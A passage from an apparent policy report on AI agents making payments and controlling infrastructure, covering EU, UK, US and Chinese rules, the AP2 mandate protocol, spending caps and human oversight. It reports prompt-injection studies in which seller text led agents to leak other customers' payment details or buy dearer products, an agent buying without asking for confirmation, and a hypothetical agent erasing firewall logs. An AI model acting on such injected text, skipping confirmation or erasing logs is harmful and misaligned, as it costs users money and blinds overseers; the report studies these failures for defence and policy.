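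The British government is considering wider changes. Its consultation on payment services ran from 14 July to 6 October 2026. According to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*, it proposed moving detailed technical requirements out of legislation and into the financial regulator's rules, which are easier to amend. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, an analysis by the law firm Ashfords, says the consultation also covers whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for agents. If they do, Britain could allow approvals that name a budget instead of a payee. That would make agents more useful but remove one of the limits that now protect their owners.

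### The gap in American law

The United States has no general rule that ties a payer's approval to an amount and a payee. Its consumer rules mainly determine who bears a loss after it occurs. The main rule for debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. A consumer who promptly reports a stolen card loses at most $50. But the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", meaning the card, code or other means of reaching the account. According to the official commentary, if a relative or co-worker receives the card and spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable until he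 or she tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

An AI agent could fit into this scheme in two ways, and the consumer loses under both. If the company that runs the agent counts as the person who received the access device, the agent is like the co-worker who overspent. If the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, the consumer initiated the transfer. The consumer's best argument is probably that a credential limited to a set amount gives no access to money above that amount. Regulation E was written long before anyone could issue such a credential to software, and its text does not settle the point.

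Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. However, use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for them. A cardholder who connects an agent to a shopping account and lets it buy there for months has helped create that belief. Regulation E does not cover business accounts, so the company that owns the office building would have to rely on its contract with the bank and on commercial law.

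In the EU and UK, a bank that ignores the payer's approval risks its own money. In the United States, a consumer who gives an agent access bears much of that risk. This gives American banks less reason to block an agent and consumers more reason to limit it themselves.

### China's three stages

China has gone furthest in writing rules specifically for AI agents that make payments. On 24 August 2026 the Payment & Clearing Association of China, an industry body, issued a self-regulatory convention on agent payment applications under the guidance of the central bank. The convention has 34 articles in eight chapters, according to 财新网's *智能体支付如何防风险？* (2026), a report from the business outlet Caixin. The convention took effect the same day and covers the association's members, including those that manage accounts, process transactions or clear payments.

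The convention applies when a member uses AI, with the user's authorisation and according to the user's real intentions, to deal with online services and to initiate and carry out payments. That definition comes from 吴 (2026), in *如何给AI支付立规矩？*, an explainer in the People's Daily. The association expects agent payments to develop in three stages:

- **Assisted payment.** The agent finds and prepares the purchase, and the user confirms the payment.
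- **Autonomous payment under preset conditions.** The agent pays by itself when conditions that the user set in advance are met.
- **Autonomous payment under general conditions.** The agent pays by itself under much broader authority.

Before members offer either form of autonomous payment to the public, they must report to the association and complete business evaluations and security tests. 杜 (2026), in *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地*, reports the association's explanation that the evaluations must cover whether the service works, is technically secure and is ethically acceptable. The association says members must also have human customer service, risk monitoring, emergency procedures and a way to roll the system back.

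This is the clearest conditional prohibition among the payment rules. It specifies a type of deployment and the steps that a firm must complete before launching it. It is weaker than a licence because the Chinese term for the reporting step, *baobei*, means putting something on record with an authority and does not by itself imply that the authority must approve. The member also appears to judge its own tests, and the association's explanation gives no pass mark. In *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》*, 吴 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the association describes the convention as a flexible form of self-regulation. The central bank's involvement nevertheless gives members a strong reason to comply.

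*严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台* (张, 2026) reports that the convention also requires members to carry out payments as the user authorised them, prevent payments that exceed this authority, and use transaction limits to stop agents from overspending. Members should explore keeping tamper-proof records of the user's authorisation, the model's decision and the payment instruction for use in disputes. They must also explore a "know your agent" procedure, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers, and should look into sorting agents into high, medium and low risk.

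Most Chinese services are still at the first stage. Alipay's AI payment service had handled more than 300 million transactions by the end of June 2026, but 吴 (2026) reports in *当AI帮人决策“买单”，如何筑牢支付安全底线* that agent payments worldwide generally still need a person's final confirmation. In the same report, Lu Lei, a deputy governor of the central bank, warned that letting unpredictable and opaque models decide on transactions could undermine trust in payments, and said that existing dispute procedures assume a human makes the final decision. The convention therefore mostly governs products that companies have not yet launched widely, and a conditional prohibition is easiest to impose before they do.

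### The British regulator's question to firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) started with the firms that will receive agents' instructions. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and begin to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

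The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls. Firms should also weigh the liabilities they would take on. A firm that deals with customers' agents must work out how to recognise an agent, which consents are in place, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. A bank that cannot answer these questions would struggle to justify accepting the payments.

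However, refusing may not be the safe choice. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, firms must work towards good results for ordinary customers, and the law firm Freshfields (2026) asks whether this effectively obliges institutions to accommodate autonomous payments for customers who want them. The duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A bank could plausibly cite it to justify either allowing or refusing these payments, at least until the FCA says more about which agents it considers acceptable.

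The expectations also apply to companies that call themselves technology providers rather than financial firms. They still need authorisation if their agents provide payment services, arrange credit or give financial advice. Here "authorisation" means the regulator's permission to run a regulated business, not a customer's consent to a payment. An AI company could have all the permissions it needs and still run an agent that makes payments nobody approved.

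The November text does not ban any type of agent payment or include a test for whether one is acceptable. More may follow, as the FCA was planning a framework in October for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported at the end of November that the FCA wanted agents to have clear limits and had given firms examples of good and poor practice.

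### A $300 limit and a $420 payment

Suppose a consumer tells an agent to buy an office chair for at most $300. The agent buys one for $420 from an honest shop. The chair arrives, but the consumer wants the money back.

The shop has done nothing wrong, and nearly every American state has a law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the deal. In the EU and UK, consumers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, which is likely to be quicker than arguing about authorisation. This right doesn't cover flights or many other bookings, so the payment rules matter more for those.

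In the EU, the result depends on how the payment went through:

- If the consumer approved $420 on a phone without reading the figure, the payment was authorised and the consumer bears the loss.
- If the consumer approved $300 and the bank let $420 through, the consumer did not consent to that payment. The bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day.
- If the shop charged a stored card under a mandate that named no exact amount, the payment may be authorised, but the consumer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected.

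The law on the last situation is unsettled for agents. What the consumer could reasonably expect depends on past spending, the terms of the contract and the circumstances. A limit typed into a chat with the agent shows what the consumer expected, but neither the bank nor the shop saw it. The case is harder if the bank used an exemption and never asked for approval. The bank would then have to prove that the consumer consented, and a court would have to decide whether an agent can give consent that the consumer had expressly withheld.

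British law currently leads to much the same answers and has the same gap. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that anyone allocating the loss must first work out whether the system exceeded the authority that the payer gave it. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has said that a principal is typically responsible for an agent that operates within its remit, but the chair was outside the remit. Bailey was also describing the law on human and corporate agents. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not itself owe the consumer $120.

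In the United States, the consumer probably bears the loss. If the agent paid by debit card, the payment does not meet Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer, because the consumer gave the agent access and received a chair. The consumer has a somewhat better chance of successfully disputing a credit card payment, but the agent's apparent authority and the benefit of the chair both count against the cardholder. The consumer could still claim against the agent's provider, but the provider's terms of service may exclude or limit such claims.

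China's convention gives the consumer a stronger starting position. It makes the licensed institution that provides the payment service primarily responsible for the safety of the user's money, and it requires members to prevent payments beyond the user's authority. If the authorisation agreement includes the $300 limit and the institution still paid $420, it has breached the convention. But the convention is an industry commitment, so a user who sued would probably have to rely on the agreement or on general law. If the user gave the limit only to an outside company's shopping agent, the institution could argue that it did not know about the limit.

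Under all four regimes, the consumer's position improves if both the agent and the payment provider hold the limit. Few consumers can count on that yet. The technology is still changing quickly. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), which summarises a June 2026 discussion, reports that four major technical standards for agent payments had appeared within a year, each working at a different layer. Many shops are unsure which to follow. In a survey reported in The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, uncertainty about which standards to adopt was the biggest barrier to preparing for sales through agents, cited by 39 per cent of respondents.

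The dispute becomes harder if the shop is a fraud and hidden text on its website tricked the agent into paying. British banks must reimburse many consumers whom criminals deceive into sending a bank transfer, but here the criminal deceived the agent rather than the consumer. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, argues that regulation has yet to catch up with this shift. In the United States, Regulation E protects a consumer when a criminal obtains the access device by fraud, but here the criminal never obtains it, because the consumer's chosen agent makes the payment using access the consumer gave it.

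## How are an AI agent's spending limits enforced, and do they hold?

A bank can enforce a limit that a customer sets for an AI agent, such as $300 for a chair, only if it knows about the limit. Payment companies are therefore developing protocols that attach the customer's limits to the agent's order in a form that shops and banks can check. Google announced one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The current version, 0.2, dates from April 2026 and adds support for purchases that an agent completes while its user is away. Work on AP2 continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

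### One purchase, step by step

AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy or pay and within what limits. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each starts in an "open" form containing the user's conditions and ends in a "closed" form covering one basket.

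AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a user who wants a pair of limited-edition sneakers and leaves the agent to buy them:

1. The agent drafts the user's conditions: one pair of a named model, from one named shop, for at most $200, within the next hour. A screen that no language model controls shows these conditions to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. This produces the signed open mandates.
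2. The agent identifies itself with a cryptographic key. The open mandates name that key, so another agent that steals them cannot use them.
3. The shop returns a basket containing one pair at $199 and signs it. Nobody can then change the price or the contents without invalidating the signature.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a digital fingerprint of this basket, which ties them to this purchase and no other.
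5. A company called the credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, checks that $199 is within the limit and that the shop is on the user's list. It then issues a payment token for this purchase, so the agent doesn't need the card number.
6. The shop checks the goods against the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token matches the basket.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts. Together with the mandates, these are evidence of what the user approved if there is a dispute.

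If a check fails, the agent receives an error and the purchase stops. A shop that can't tell whether its product meets the conditions can ask the user to come back and confirm. The process is simpler when the user is present throughout, because they approve the finished basket instead of a set of conditions.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the checks to run in deterministic code, even if a shop or wallet uses a language model to communicate with the agent. Deterministic code always gives the same answer for the same input.

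Few people have been able to test this in real use. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues reported in *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026) that no complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so they built their own to study it.

### Know your agent

The key in step 2 shows that this is the agent the user authorised, but not who built it or whether anyone has tested it. AP2 is designed to constrain agents without requiring trust in them, and leaves shops and other protocols to decide which agents to deal with.

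The Chinese card network UnionPay gives identity a larger role in its Agentic Payment Open Protocol, which it launched in April 2026 with 19 partners. According to Caixin Global (2026), the protocol verifies the agent's identity, the user's intent and the transaction, and uses one-time payment tokens with limits. It also proposes that agents register under a "know your agent" procedure. UnionPay's press release, AAP's *UnionPay Launches Agentic Payment Open Protocol Framework*, lists agent identity management first among the framework's four core capabilities. According to The Paypers, the others include services for confirming the user's consent and activating agent payments. Both UnionPay's protocol and AP2 restrict the payment credential. The main difference is that UnionPay makes registering agents part of the payment system, while AP2 leaves it to others.

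Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, goes further with a protocol that gives each agent a digital identity and a trust rating that controls how much autonomy it gets, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol*. The rating works like a staged release run by a payment company, but its usefulness depends on what evidence can raise or lower an agent's rating.

The global card networks have not agreed on a common check. Their joint standards body, EMVCo, has drafted a framework that would let shops, banks and networks register and look up what a consumer authorised, and it may add "know your agent" functions later. The draft is a consultation and nobody has to adopt it, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. Mastercard has its own system for recording consumers' authority, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with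 Google and aligned with AP2. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were trying to make their protocols work together, McConvey (2026) reported in September in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*.

These checks would help a shop tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot, and could help a bank block an agent with a known flaw. They do much less against manipulation, because an agent with a valid identity, a good rating and a real customer can still be misled by a false claim on a product page.

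### A limit in the prompt and a limit at the bank

A spending limit written into an agent's instructions holds only as long as the model follows them. Training can make that more likely but can't guarantee it.

A bank that holds the same limit only compares the payment amount with it, so no product description can affect the result. The instruction affects how often an agent overspends, while the bank's limit caps the size of each payment. AP2's documentation likewise assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

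The bank's limit loses this advantage if the agent can change it, for instance because it has the password to the banking app. It also matters who operates the check. AP2 lets the company behind a shopping agent act as its own credential provider. The code may still be deterministic, but a company that profits from more purchases would then be enforcing the spending limit.

Enforcement also depends on someone having set a limit. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, examined the two sample shopping agents that come with AP2 version 0.2. The sample for purchases without the user present sets a maximum amount and a list of payees. The sample for purchases with the user present leaves the list of conditions empty, and the software treats an empty list as satisfied. The user still approves the basket, which reduces the risk, but a developer who copies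 this sample starts with no limits.

AP2's documentation defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50. A developer who enters cents where the software expects dollars would set the limit a hundred times too high.

### The most that an agent can lose

Suppose an account holds $8,000, and the bank limits an agent to $50 a purchase and $200 a day. The agent starts making bad purchases, and it takes three days for the user to notice and revoke its access. It can make four $50 purchases a day, so the most it can lose is

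3 × $200 = $600.

Without the daily cap, the agent can repeat the $50 purchase until the $8,000 balance runs out. That takes 160 purchases, or less than three minutes at one a second. With a daily cap D, a balance B and T days before revocation, the largest possible loss is the smaller of B and D × T.

The result depends on how the bank counts:

- **When the day starts.** If the cap resets at midnight, 72 hours that begin on a Monday afternoon include parts of four calendar days, and the agent can spend $800. A cap on any rolling 24-hour period keeps the loss to $600.
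- **What the cap covers.** If each of five approved payees has a separate cap of $200 a day, the agent can spend $3,000 in three days. The payment company Dakota gives each payee its own budget unless an overall ceiling applies, and therefore requires such a ceiling before a customer can add a payee.
- **Who keeps the total.** AP2's standard conditions include a maximum for each payment and a total budget for repeated payments, but no daily cap. A total budget of $600 has the advantage that it holds however late the user revokes the agent's access. However, someone must keep a running total, and two wallets that each count only their own payments could together allow $1,200.

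An agent could also try to use one mandate for several purchases at once. AP2 requires the agent's software to wait until the first attempt has failed before it tries another, but it permits rather than requires payment companies to reject overlapping attempts. Aviv and colleagues rate the reuse of mandates as medium severity, at 6.3 out of 10 with one agent and 6.7 when several agents can act simultaneously. The safest arrangement is for the company that issues the payment token to subtract its amount from the budget before issuing another token.

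### Attacks on buying agents

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), the first published attack study of AP2, tested version 0.1. It showed that outside text can distort an agent's reasoning before anyone signs a mandate, so that a valid signature confirms a purchase the user did not want. The study demonstrated this problem more than it measured it. According to Louck and colleagues, it used one model, one shopping task and ten trials, with no normal purchases for comparison.

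Louck and colleagues ran a much larger study on version 0.2, with fictional users and payment details. In their scenarios the user is honest, but a malicious seller controls the text in a product listing. They measured three kinds of failure on the small Gemini models associated with AP2's sample agents:

| Failure | Model | Trials | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieves another customer's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
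| Agent submits an altered basket | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Agent chooses a dearer product because of a false claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The first two rates are from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the wording of the attacks. In the first round, only 32 and 14 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The figures therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve, but are a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary shopping.

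The false claims also worked on larger models. Across 17 Google models, the attack's success rate ranged from 23.3 to 73.3 per cent. It was 61.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more capable than the Flash-Lite versions, and 41.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The rate was only 1.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often checked the claim with the seller or declined to recommend the unfamiliar product. Models can evidently learn to resist this attack, but a more expensive or more capable model has not necessarily done so.

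Google's own consumer assistant rejected the false claim in all eight trials in which the researchers pasted the text into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials in which the assistant fetched a web page with the same text. It never recommended the more expensive product when the page left the claim out. Twelve trials are too few to establish a precise rate, but the contrast suggests that a filter on what users type does not protect an agent from what it reads elsewhere.

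The researchers then applied AP2's limits to the purchases that attackers had manipulated, using results from 27 models. The list of approved payees blocked all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A ceiling of $349, the displayed price, blocked all 534 payments that the attack had raised to $401.35. The limits worked regardless of which model had made the mistake, because no model took part in the check.

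All 597 baskets with an unrequested extra item passed the same ceiling, because the total had not changed. AP2 also has a condition that lists the permitted items and their quantities, which should block an extra item if the user has set it. But to set it, users would have to know exactly which products they wanted. AP2 therefore gives more protection to a user who knows the model number than to one who asks for "a good kettle", although the second user probably has more use for an agent.

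Spending limits don't prevent the theft of another customer's payment details, because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a basket or a closed mandate to check. The wallet can prevent it by refusing requests about anyone except the logged-in user. Google accepted the researchers' report of this flaw as a moderate-severity bug.

Aviv and colleagues looked beyond manipulated listings and identified 48 threats to AP2. They rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment and demonstrated all eight on their test system. Manipulating what an agent reads before signing scored 7.2, just inside the high-risk range. The score combines standard ratings of an attack's ease and potential damage with ratings of features such as the agent's autonomy and tool use. It helps decide what to fix first, but it does not estimate how often an attack would happen.

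### Bad purchases within the limits

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before making a purchase, but it bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees, without asking him. No attacker was involved, and a $50 spending cap would not have blocked the purchase.

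Agents can also choose badly without making an obvious mistake. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents searched, negotiated and traded for customers and businesses. The models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. The customers and businesses were synthetic, so the effect could be quite different in real shops. But a seller could profit from this bias without hiding any instructions or pushing an agent past its spending limit.

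One response is to ask the user before the agent chooses a more expensive product. Louck and colleagues tested a rule that compares the agent's choice with the cheapest product that meets the request. It flagged all 68 manipulated purchases. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product that stated no budget, but none of the eight that did state one. The rule treats a budget as permission to spend that much, so a shopper who would have been happy with a $30 kettle but allows $50 may get a $45 one without being asked. The rule also misses a bad product if it is the cheapest.

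An approved payee can be a fraud, too. Suppose the user adds a fake furniture shop to the list because its website looks convincing. The agent can send it $200 a day, and each payment passes every check. The caps don't stop the fraud, but they limit the loss to $600 over three days.

Marketplaces weaken payee lists further. Aviv and colleagues explain that a user may approve a marketplace by name while a hidden seller sets the price and supplies the goods. One entry on the list can then allow payments to thousands of sellers, and the user's protection depends on how well the marketplace screens them.

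Consumers seem to recognise that choosing and paying carry different risks. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56 per cent of respondents would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 per cent would let it authorise payments. The experiments suggest that letting an agent compare products is also risky, since a person who approves a manipulated recommendation loses as much money as if the agent had made the payment itself.

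### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock markets faced a similar problem long before AI agents. A broker with direct access to an exchange can send thousands of orders a second, and its customers' programs may send orders through it too. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which requires such brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits before they reach the market. The broker must control these limits even when a customer's program sends the orders. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, the rule is meant to protect the broker's finances, other market participants and the stability of the financial system.

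The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital lost $460 million. Knight had installed new order-routing code, but a technician had missed one of eight servers. That server still contained an old, unused function, which the new orders activated by accident. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. Knight lost the money getting out of these positions.

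The SEC found that one of Knight's internal systems had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the emails were not designed as alerts, so staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

Knight's own limits did not stop the trading either, because the firm had not connected them to the system that sent orders. It kept trading after it exceeded them, while its technicians looked for the fault, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

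The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3 per cent of the loss, so the prospect of such a loss was by far the stronger incentive to take care, and even that had not been enough. The case supports placing limits outside the trading software, but it also shows that a firm legally required to have limits may still fail to connect them.

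AP2 puts its main financial check at a similar point, just before the agent receives the means to pay. A bank or wallet that copied the market access rule would set a maximum loss for each agent and test that the payment system refuses any payment that would exceed it before issuing a credential. US law requires brokers to have such controls, whereas AP2 is voluntary and its own software will accept a mandate with no limits.

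## When may AI control critical infrastructure without a person in charge?

Nobody can cap the damage from opening the wrong valve the way a bank can cap the money an agent loses. Engineers instead limit physical damage with equipment that stops a dangerous process whatever the rest of the plant is doing, and with people who can take over. Whether AI may run a plant alone depends on how much of that protection would remain.

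### Inside a water plant

Suppose a small town's water plant adds chlorine to kill germs. A sensor in the outlet pipe measures 0.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre. A controller, a small industrial computer, compares this with a target of 1.0, called the set point, and speeds up the dosing pump. It repeats this check every second or so, and no one approves the individual changes. An operator in the control room watches the readings, responds to alarms and raises the set point when the river turns muddy.

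A separate safety system has its own sensor, logic and switch for the pump's power. If chlorine reaches 3 milligrams, it stops the dosing, whatever the controller or operator has ordered. The separation is meant to keep a fault or an intruder in the controller from also disabling the shutdown, but safety systems can be attacked too. In 2017, attackers using the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and the plant shut down, apparently because the attackers made a mistake.

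All this equipment is operational technology. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote, describes it with the Purdue model, a standard map of industrial networks. Sensors and pumps are at level 0, controllers at level 1 and the operator's screens at level 2. Level 3 holds site-wide systems, such as the archive of past readings, and levels 4 and 5 are the office network.

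AI is already used at most of these levels. According to the agencies, predictive models trained on sensor data typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they might detect early signs of pump failure. Some modern controllers also run small pre-trained models. Large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. A language-model agent that changes the chlorine set point is therefore acting on the control system from the office levels. The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI, without giving the AI a standing connection into the plant.

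### Four degrees of control

Suppose an AI system calculates that a plant's set point should rise from 1.0 to 1.2. What happens next depends on how much control the system has over the plant.

| Degree of control | What the AI does | What the operator does | Nearest US nuclear level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Displays the suggestion | Decides and enters the new value | 1 or 2 |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the change and waits | Accepts or rejects it | 2 |
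| Acts while a person watches | Changes the value and reports it | Reverses it if necessary | 3 |
| Acts alone | Changes the value | Nothing, or reads about it later | 4 |

The last column refers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan for AI, published in 2023. Its levels 1 to 4 are insight, collaboration, operation and fully autonomous, and level 0 means no AI. These levels only loosely match the four degrees. A system's level also depends on what the AI's output could affect, so advice belongs at level 1 if it cannot influence the plant's safety or control and at level 2 if it can. At level 2 a person checks the recommendation and carries it out, whereas an agent that acts after approval carries out the change itself.

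The commission presents the levels as notional and uses them to prepare for what nuclear companies might propose. The plan does not forbid any of them. The commission's operating rules for large reactors are stricter in practice, because they have long required a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

A plant can use several degrees of human oversight at once. The water plant might let AI adjust the chlorine within a narrow range on its own, require a person's approval for changes outside that range, and let AI only give advice about the main valves. A statement that a utility "uses AI with human oversight" is not very informative unless it specifies which actions the oversight covers.

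### Is anyone able to intervene in time?

Whether control counts as supervised depends partly on whether someone can intervene in time. For a particular action, that is possible only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to correct < time until serious harm.

Suppose the AI sets the chlorine far too high, the safety system fails, and treated water spends two hours in a tank before it reaches the town. The sensor shows the problem within five minutes, and the operator needs 15 minutes to understand it and one minute to stop the water, for a total of at most 21 minutes. An operator on call at home, who needs an extra hour to get to the plant, could still stop the water within 81 minutes, before it reaches the town.

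If the same AI closes a valve on a long water main too quickly, however, the pressure wave can burst the pipe within seconds, before even an attentive operator can intervene. The AI is therefore supervised when it doses chlorine but not when it moves the valve, even though the plant, software and operator are the same. Hiring a second operator would not help, but fitting a valve that physically cannot close in less than a few minutes would give the operator more time to prevent harm.

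A protective relay monitors a power line and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault, such as a tree touching the line. On a high-voltage line, the relay and breaker usually disconnect the fault within about a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve the action first. A conventional relay isn't AI, so it falls outside the forbidden category of unsupervised infrastructure control by AI agents. Engineers calculate its settings in advance and test how it responds.

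If a manufacturer replaced that fixed logic with a trained model, the device would meet the definition. Forbidding it just for that would make little sense, since a person cannot do the job. People can supervise such a device in advance by freezing the model, testing it on recorded and simulated faults, and allowing it only to open one breaker. An agent that rewrites the settings of hundreds of relays deserves much more suspicion. Changing settings is rarely urgent, so waiting for an engineer's approval does little harm, and a wrong setting may go unnoticed until the next fault, when the relay acts too quickly for anyone to correct it.

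Suppose one person supervises forty unstaffed pumping stations that AI controls. Each alarm takes three minutes to handle, and a station floods 20 minutes after a fault. If six stations raise alarms at the same time, the operator finishes the last one after 18 minutes. A seventh would take until minute 21, so that station would flood. The operator may therefore be able to supervise all forty on an ordinary night but not in a storm, when many pumps are likely to have trouble at once.

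On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo said that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays contributed to congestion. Having enough staff for an average hour is a poor guide to whether AI is supervised, because the need for people peaks when something goes wrong in many places at once.

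Hospitals, banks and utilities depend on cloud computing, and an AI agent with administrator rights to a cloud system can delete a database and its backups in seconds. Somebody watching a live log of the agent's commands would learn of the deletion only after it happened, so the third degree of control doesn't protect against this. The owner needs either to require approval beforehand or to delay permanent deletion, for example by having the cloud provider keep deleted data for a week.

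An agent may also destroy the records that people need to supervise it. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives an agent broad access to install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the request comes from outside the privileged IT group. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs.

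### What the infrastructure agencies advise

The principles from CISA and its partners are the most specific official advice on AI in control systems. Their firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information and AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. At the water plant, this would mean that a language model should have no part in deciding whether to stop the dosing pump. The statement is close to an absolute prohibition, since the agencies don't name a test that would lift it.

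The document is less strict about other forms of control, which it limits rather than forbids. Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for the process. Where AI does update control logic directly, operators should add points at which a person must intervene, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees with the first. They should also define when the plant will switch from AI back to conventional automation or manual control.

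Both of the document's worked examples use AI cautiously, to predict when machines need maintenance. In one, a fictional company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, and the main risk it lists is replacing a part too early. In the other, the system can read the plant's data but cannot change anything. An operator cannot learn from either example how much evidence would justify letting AI move from advice to control.

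The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to take over manually when it fails, and they recommend keeping those skills in practice. A plant could have a working manual switch but nobody on the night shift who has run the process by hand for years. Vendors also increasingly build AI into their devices, so the agencies advise buyers to demand contracts that give details of these features and let the buyer control when to disable them.

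The document states that it imposes no requirements and that any action under it is voluntary. The six-agency guidance of May 2026 refers readers to it for operational technology.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its entry on critical infrastructure in Annex III covers only AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's health and safety. One example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

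AI that watches for dangerous pressure in a water main would probably count as a safety component. AI that adjusts pump speeds to save electricity might not, even though it moves equipment and the pressure monitor only raises an alarm. The line is not sharp, because the Act's definition also covers parts whose failure would endanger people. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reads the Commission's draft guidelines as a narrow test, in which a system must meet several conditions at once. A cloud agent that uses administrator rights for routine maintenance could therefore do great damage to critical digital infrastructure without being high-risk under this entry.

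Systems that do qualify must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, under Article 14. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of malfunction, override its output and stop it safely. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

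Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action of an infrastructure system. The Act could therefore allow AI that acts while a person watches, and perhaps a very fast protective device with safeguards built in beforehand. An agent that no one could stop would be much harder to reconcile with the Act. In this report's terms, Article 14 is permission with duties, though one of those duties comes close to ruling out unsupervised control.

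The 2026 amendment also delays these duties to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and those sections include both articles. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, notes that the bodies writing technical standards to help companies comply missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A utility that wants to comply early must therefore decide largely by itself what counts as effective oversight of a pump controller.

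### Two failed bills in California

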